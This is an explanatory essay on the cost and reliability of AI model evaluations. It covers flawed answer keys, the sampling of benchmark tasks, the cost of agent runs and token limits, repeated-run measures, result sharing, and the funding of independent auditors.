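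Only about nine people completed the trial's core tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it can't show what newer models would do. It was also far slower and more expensive than the question set, which takes a few hours to run on each new model. The question set could still serve as a cheap screen for the trial, but its score doesn't estimate the trial's result.

### Do rankings survive?

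Defenders of benchmarks can reply that most people want to know which model is better, and that errors affecting every model equally don't change the ranking. The corrections to FrontierMath support this argument, since the models' rankings stayed similar even though their scores changed a great deal.

Suppose 40% of a test's answer keys are wrong, the questions with wrong keys are no harder than the rest, and no model ever gives an answer that matches a wrong key. Two models that can really solve 70% and 60% of the questions will score 42% and 36%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent would need almost three times as many questions to separate the models with the same confidence as on a test with correct keys.

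Wrong answer keys can change the ranking of models if some models match them. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong. Model A can answer 90% of the questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 81%. Model B can answer only 85% correctly but has memorised the wrong keys, so it scores 86.5%. A model is more likely to match a wrong key on a multiple-choice exam, which has only a few wrong answers to choose from, than on FrontierMath, where a wrong answer could be almost any number. According to a Stanford news article (2025), flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

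Rankings are also less reliable when the test leaves out something on which the models differ. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index but were 17 points apart in Epoch's hand-graded work.

A ranking doesn't show whether a model has passed a fixed threshold. OpenAI uses evaluation results in deployment and safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that benchmarks are also used in the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risks. If a developer calls in experts only when a model scores above 50%, a change from 35% to 73% reverses the decision, even if the model's rank stays the same.

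### Cheaper audits

Better models make errors in benchmarks easier to find. An agent can compare a task's description with its tests, run different solutions and read hundreds of failed attempts much faster than an engineer could. AI-assisted review showed how extensive the errors in FrontierMath were, and OpenAI credits agents with finding problems that were once too costly to look for at scale.

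People still did much of the reviewing. Five engineers each reviewed 286 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took half an hour at $100 an hour, the total would have been $71,500, more than the $48,000 assumed earlier for writing a set of 48 machine-checked tasks. The agents couldn't fully replace the engineers because they found fewer broken tasks. The difference was largest for tests that checked too little, which the agents named as the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

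The engineers reviewed only the tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so their work doesn't show how many of the other 445 are broken. A model used as an auditor may also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, so its answer matches the key and the error goes unnoticed.

Auditors also tend to start with tasks that models fail, because a strong model's failure may mean the task is faulty. They therefore find overly strict tests more often than overly lenient ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had passed and found kinds of faults that an audit of failures would miss. Reading a random sample of both passes and failures would give a fairer estimate, but would mean paying experts to grade again.

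### Publishing a verdict on the benchmark

Someone choosing a benchmark usually can't audit it. In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as an effort to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The reviews classify each benchmark as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information for a verdict. This helps readers avoid tests with known faults and gives developers a reason to fix their tests.

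In July 2026, for example, Generality Labs, an independent auditor that Epoch AI pays, reviewed EBR-bench, before there was a standard format for verdicts. It praised the game as "extremely well constructed" and found a bug in the software, which Epoch fixed. It was less convinced that the benchmark measured learning well, because the note-taking setup might hold models back. Epoch had already started comparing scores after ten games with scores after two, to separate learning from initial skill. But it turned down most of the auditor's other suggestions, including regular prompts to reorganise notes, saying that managing notes unprompted is part of what it wants to measure.

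That disagreement was about what the benchmark should measure, so a label of "verified" or "flawed" can't settle it. Two evaluators could accept every fact in a review and still disagree about whether the benchmark suits their purpose. Such a label can also go out of date. The auditor found no particular flaws in the game's tasks in July, but by late September GPT-6 Astra had shown that a single card could defeat much of the tasks' purpose.

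## Can evaluation stay affordable when each task is a long agent run?

Automated evaluation became cheap partly because running the model cost so little. A model answers a multiple-choice question in seconds for a fraction of a cent, so the whole evaluation cost little once software or another model took over the grading. An agent may work on a single task for hours and read and write millions of tokens, and cheaper grading doesn't reduce the cost of running it.

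In the earlier examples, the evaluator had $10,000 and paid $5 a run. With free machine checking, the budget covered 2,000 runs and gave a standard error of 1.1 points. At $100 a run, the same budget covers 100 runs, and the standard error rises to 5 points. At $500 a run, it covers 20 runs, with a standard error of 11 points.

Letting a model grade some of the outputs also saves less when runs are expensive. Suppose an expert grade costs $50 and automated grades have a correlation of 0.8 with expert grades. At $5 a run, combining the two kinds of grade saves a third of the cost, because experts can skip three quarters of the outputs. Once a run costs more than about $89, the best plan is for experts to grade every output. At $500 a run, for example, skipping a $50 expert grade saves little relative to the cost of the run.

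### How question-and-answer tests got smaller

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found ways to shrink question-and-answer tests, which were already expensive for some of them. Stanford's HELM suite, released in 2022, tested 30 models on 42 kinds of test for roughly $100,000 in total, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Developers who test every intermediate version of a model pay for the tests many times over. The makers of Pythia, a family of research models, released 2,464 such versions, and evaluating that many can cost more than the training did.

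One way to ask fewer questions comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, a model three units above the difficulty succeeds 95% of the time.

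The information that a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P, the chance of success, is 50%. At 95% it is less than a fifth as large, so it takes five or six easy questions to provide as much information as one well-matched question. A question with a low a provides little information about any model. Sometimes a is low because the answer key is wrong, so able models fail the question too. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the theory by choosing each question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability, as some computerised exams do.

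*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) applied item response theory to cut MMLU from roughly 14,000 questions to 100. It used results from models that had already answered every question to describe the abilities each question required, then grouped similar questions and kept one from each group. A new model answers only those 100, and the method estimates its abilities from those answers to predict its results on the rest. For newly released models, the estimated score was within 1.9 points of the true one on average.

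Most of that 140-fold reduction in questions came from accepting an error of about two points. For a model that gets 65% of MMLU right, a random sample of about 360 questions would have the same average error, so choosing the questions well cut their number by a further factor of three or four.

Yotam Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, evaluates every model roughly and then tests only the models near the top more thoroughly. With 30 models, for instance, an evaluator might ask each one 20 questions and then ask the best three another 980, for about 3,500 answers instead of 30,000. The weaker models get imprecise scores, but few people need to know their exact rank.

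### What an agent evaluation costs

The best public record of agent costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents with shared software. The project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each, but a single evaluation on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, could cost $2,829, or about $17 a task.

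Some of the variation comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577, while another running GPT-5 scored 42% for $171. An evaluator can save a lot by choosing an efficient scaffold. But the score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a cheaper scaffold may lower a good model's score.

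Errors in the test environment waste money too. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, they affected about 40% of runs. Testing the setup on a cheap model first would catch some of these errors before the evaluator pays for an expensive one. The shared software also runs tasks on hundreds of machines at once, which cuts the wait from weeks to hours but doesn't reduce the number of tokens used.

The leaderboard has since grown, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because they cost too much to run. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and found only nine models with results on every benchmark. If one model has run only with one scaffold and a second only with another, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores comes from the models rather than the scaffolds.

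### Testing agents on fewer tasks

Ndzomga (2026), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried to shrink agent benchmarks by keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. According to item response theory, these tasks should best separate agents of similar ability. The table shows the cost of one evaluation on six of the leaderboard's benchmarks and the number of tasks left after this filter.

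| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | 82 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (coding) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | 21 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | 95 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | 15 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | $56 | $276 | 93 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | 28 |

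The filter would cut the combined median cost from $723 to about $276. It removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, which reduces the cost of an evaluation by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a range of 2 to 3.5. Both ranges are far below HELM's factor of 100 to 200.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50, so it could not be reduced a hundredfold. Success on a few tasks is also weak evidence about the others, because the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks from the same benchmark was between 0.03 and 0.30. Item response theory needs many earlier results to describe each task, but all but one of the benchmarks that Ndzomga studied had results from fewer than 40 agents.

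Predictions also become less accurate when the scaffold changes, because a new scaffold can make some tasks easier and others harder. When Ndzomga used the best selection method for each benchmark to predict agents' full scores, the predictions explained 90% of the variation between agents. For agents with a scaffold new to the method, that share fell to 65%. Rankings were more reliable, with about 90% of pairs of agents still in the right order. The filter therefore suits a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

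Even for rankings, the filter did no better on average than a random sample of the same size on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command-line terminal. It was clearly better on CORE-Bench Hard, where the correlation between the short and full rankings was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random samples. The filter needs 5 to 15 agents to attempt the full benchmark first, and it fails if few tasks are of middling difficulty. A sudden jump in capability can also make it obsolete, because if two new models pass every task it kept, the evaluator has to go back to the hard tasks the filter removed.

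Another approach is to choose tasks without using past results. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tested 14 ways of doing this, including one from software testing that sorts tasks into categories and draws from each. Running GPT 5.2 Codex on a fifth of SWE-bench Verified cost $47 instead of $225. Any sample of that size would save about as much, so the reason to choose carefully is to get a more precise estimate. At a pass rate of 70%, a random 100 of the 500 tasks would already estimate the full score with a standard error of about 4 points.

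Some evaluations are hard to shorten because the agent has to train models. In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past data-science competitions and gets 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. The full set takes 1,800 processor hours and costs about $5,500. The evaluator could allow less time, but that would change the task. PaperBench has a version that doesn't run the agent's code. This halves the cost of the agents' work to about $4,000, but it doesn't show whether the code would reproduce the paper's results.

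### Paying for the same task eight times

A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed every time, and a single run per task can't show whether it will. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance for that task is p^k.

The best-known example comes from early results on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on simulated airline and retail requests. An agent passed 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If it had a 60% chance of passing each task, it would have passed under 2% of them all eight times, so it must have been far more dependable on some tasks than on others. For example, it would score about 60% and 25% if it always passed a quarter of the tasks and passed the rest 47% of the time.

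To estimate pass^k from n runs, an evaluator calculates the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes. With seven passes in eight runs, 21 of the 28 possible pairs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 75%. The estimate of pass^8 is zero because the only set of eight includes the failure. Estimating pass^8 takes at least eight runs per task, which would raise the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's evaluation from about $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation from about $9,500 to $76,000.

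For an evaluator who only wants a precise average, running new tasks reduces the error more than repeating old ones, if the new tasks are already written. An evaluator who needs pass^8 can stop repeating a task after its first failure, because later successes can't change the result. In the example where the agent always passes a quarter of the tasks, this takes about 3.4 runs per task on average. If every benchmark followed that pattern, the bill would be about $136,000 instead of $320,000. The saving shrinks as agents improve. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time would need 6.7 runs per task on average.

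### Where to stop a run

Evaluators can also save money by limiting how many tokens an agent may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in March 2026 that such limits used to make little difference, because many models soon stopped making progress. But it said that since November 2025, the newest models had made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks.

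In July 2026, AISI followed up with a broader set of tests, reported in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with limits of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million.

Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer. The number of tokens grows roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete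 it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The token limit can greatly affect a headline result. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

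Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit also understates progress and can bias comparisons between models as well as their individual scores. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten the estimated time for the horizon to double by more than a third.

Raising the token limit costs more than the extra successes suggest. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks at an average price of $2 per million tokens and stops work on each task as soon as it succeeds. It solves 60 tasks using an average of 1 million tokens each, and another eight using an average of 20 million each. It cannot solve the remaining 32.

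| | Limit of 2.5 million | Limit of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 68 |
| Tokens on solved tasks | 60 million | 220 million |
| Tokens on unsolved tasks | 100 million | 1,600 million |
| Total cost | $320 | $3,640 |

The higher limit raises the score by eight points and the cost by a factor of 11. Almost 90% of the money goes on tasks that the agent never solves, but the evaluator can't tell in advance which failed tasks the agent would solve under the higher limit.

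If the software can save and resume a run, the evaluator could continue a random ten of the 40 unfinished tasks. If two succeed, the estimated score at the higher limit is 60 + 40 × 2/10, or 68%. The total cost would be about $1,150, a third of the price of continuing all 40, but the estimate would have a sampling error of about 4 points. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs and to identify the point where extra tokens stop helping. It recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget, and treating the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested.

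More tokens don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. An evaluator might therefore keep a low token limit for written advice and pay for a high one in cybersecurity.

How the agent uses the tokens also matters. It can use them on one long attempt or several short ones, and more attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 94% of the time, but all eight will succeed less than 0.01% of the time. The first figure is relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, and the second to a company that has to trust every result.

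### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the price of a given level of performance is falling. The price of finding errors in economics papers, for example, fell ninetyfold. An evaluator who keeps the same tasks and accepts any model that reaches the same score can therefore expect much lower bills.

However, most evaluators want to test the newest model on tasks hard enough to challenge it. The cost depends on that model's price per token and how many tokens it uses, and neither necessarily falls when last year's level of performance gets cheaper. Leading models can also cost far more per token than small ones. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

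AISI had earlier estimated, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, that the time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. If the tokens needed keep rising with task length as AISI found, testing a leading model at the edge of its ability would take about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year as the year before. The price of a leading model's tokens would then have to fall by 71% to 83% a year to keep the cost of each run constant.

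A single task can already cost as much as an entire benchmark used to. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens, which would cost $2,000 at the illustrative price above. According to The Decoder, METR gave six models computing budgets of up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. If all six used their full budgets, evaluating them on this one task would cost $60,000.

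### Paying once and sharing the results

Several groups may pay for nearly the same runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a developer testing its own model, an academic group repeating part of the work, an auditor testing the versions it cares about, and a journalist checking the leaderboard. Most publish only a single score, which is of little use to the next group.

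Sharing the result of every run would let others build on it. EvalEval, a research coalition hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, produced *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. It also runs Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for evaluation results, with software that converts logs from popular evaluation tools. Ndzomga asks for something simpler, a single file with a row for each agent and task that records the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Publishing this file costs almost nothing because the evaluator already has the information.

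Ndzomga's filter depends on results for individual tasks. Researchers can also use these results to compare two models task by task or to look for tasks that every good model fails. Full logs are even more useful. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. By analysing the logs, they found that one τ-bench scaffold had leaked test data, and they removed the scaffold in December 2025.

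*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every compression technique combined. That seems too strong, since using a result twice halves the cost per use, while Ndzomga's filter cuts the number of tasks by 63% overall. The two methods can be combined, and if both achieved their full savings, two groups sharing the results would each pay less than a fifth of the original cost.

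Sharing evaluation results has drawbacks. Published tasks and logs can end up in training data, and some biology and cybersecurity results are too dangerous to release. An auditor who relies on a developer's results also has to trust that the developer didn't leave out the bad ones. Rerunning a random tenth of a 500-task benchmark would expose invented results, but 50 tasks are too few to detect a score that is three points too high. Somebody also still has to pay for the first evaluation of each new model.

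### Who can pay

Developers can most easily pay for that first set, since they own the models and need the results anyway. Outsiders have more trouble, because testing six models three times each on PaperBench would cost about $170,000, a lot for a university research group. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that good security benchmarks were becoming too expensive for some testers because of the computing they require. Some testers also said developers were giving them days instead of weeks to study a model before its release.

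In October 2026, METR put the cost of an incident investigation at about $400,000 for six days and over $10 million for a two-month study. These figures show how much outside scrutiny of agents can cost, but they are not the prices of an ordinary capability evaluation, because an investigation has to explain why a model did something as well as record what it did. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and a two-month study would use about a seventh of that.

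Few independent evaluators have that much money, and even those that do may rely on developers for access. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens for its evaluations. AVERI, which audits AI companies, refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives, but it too accepts credits for using models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

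Credits from the company being audited can cover much of the cost of long agent runs, and they are worth less to an auditor than cash because they can't pay salaries. But the company can withdraw them, and an auditor with no other way to pay for tokens may hesitate to publish a harsh result. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested that the industry could pool its funding for audits, which would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.
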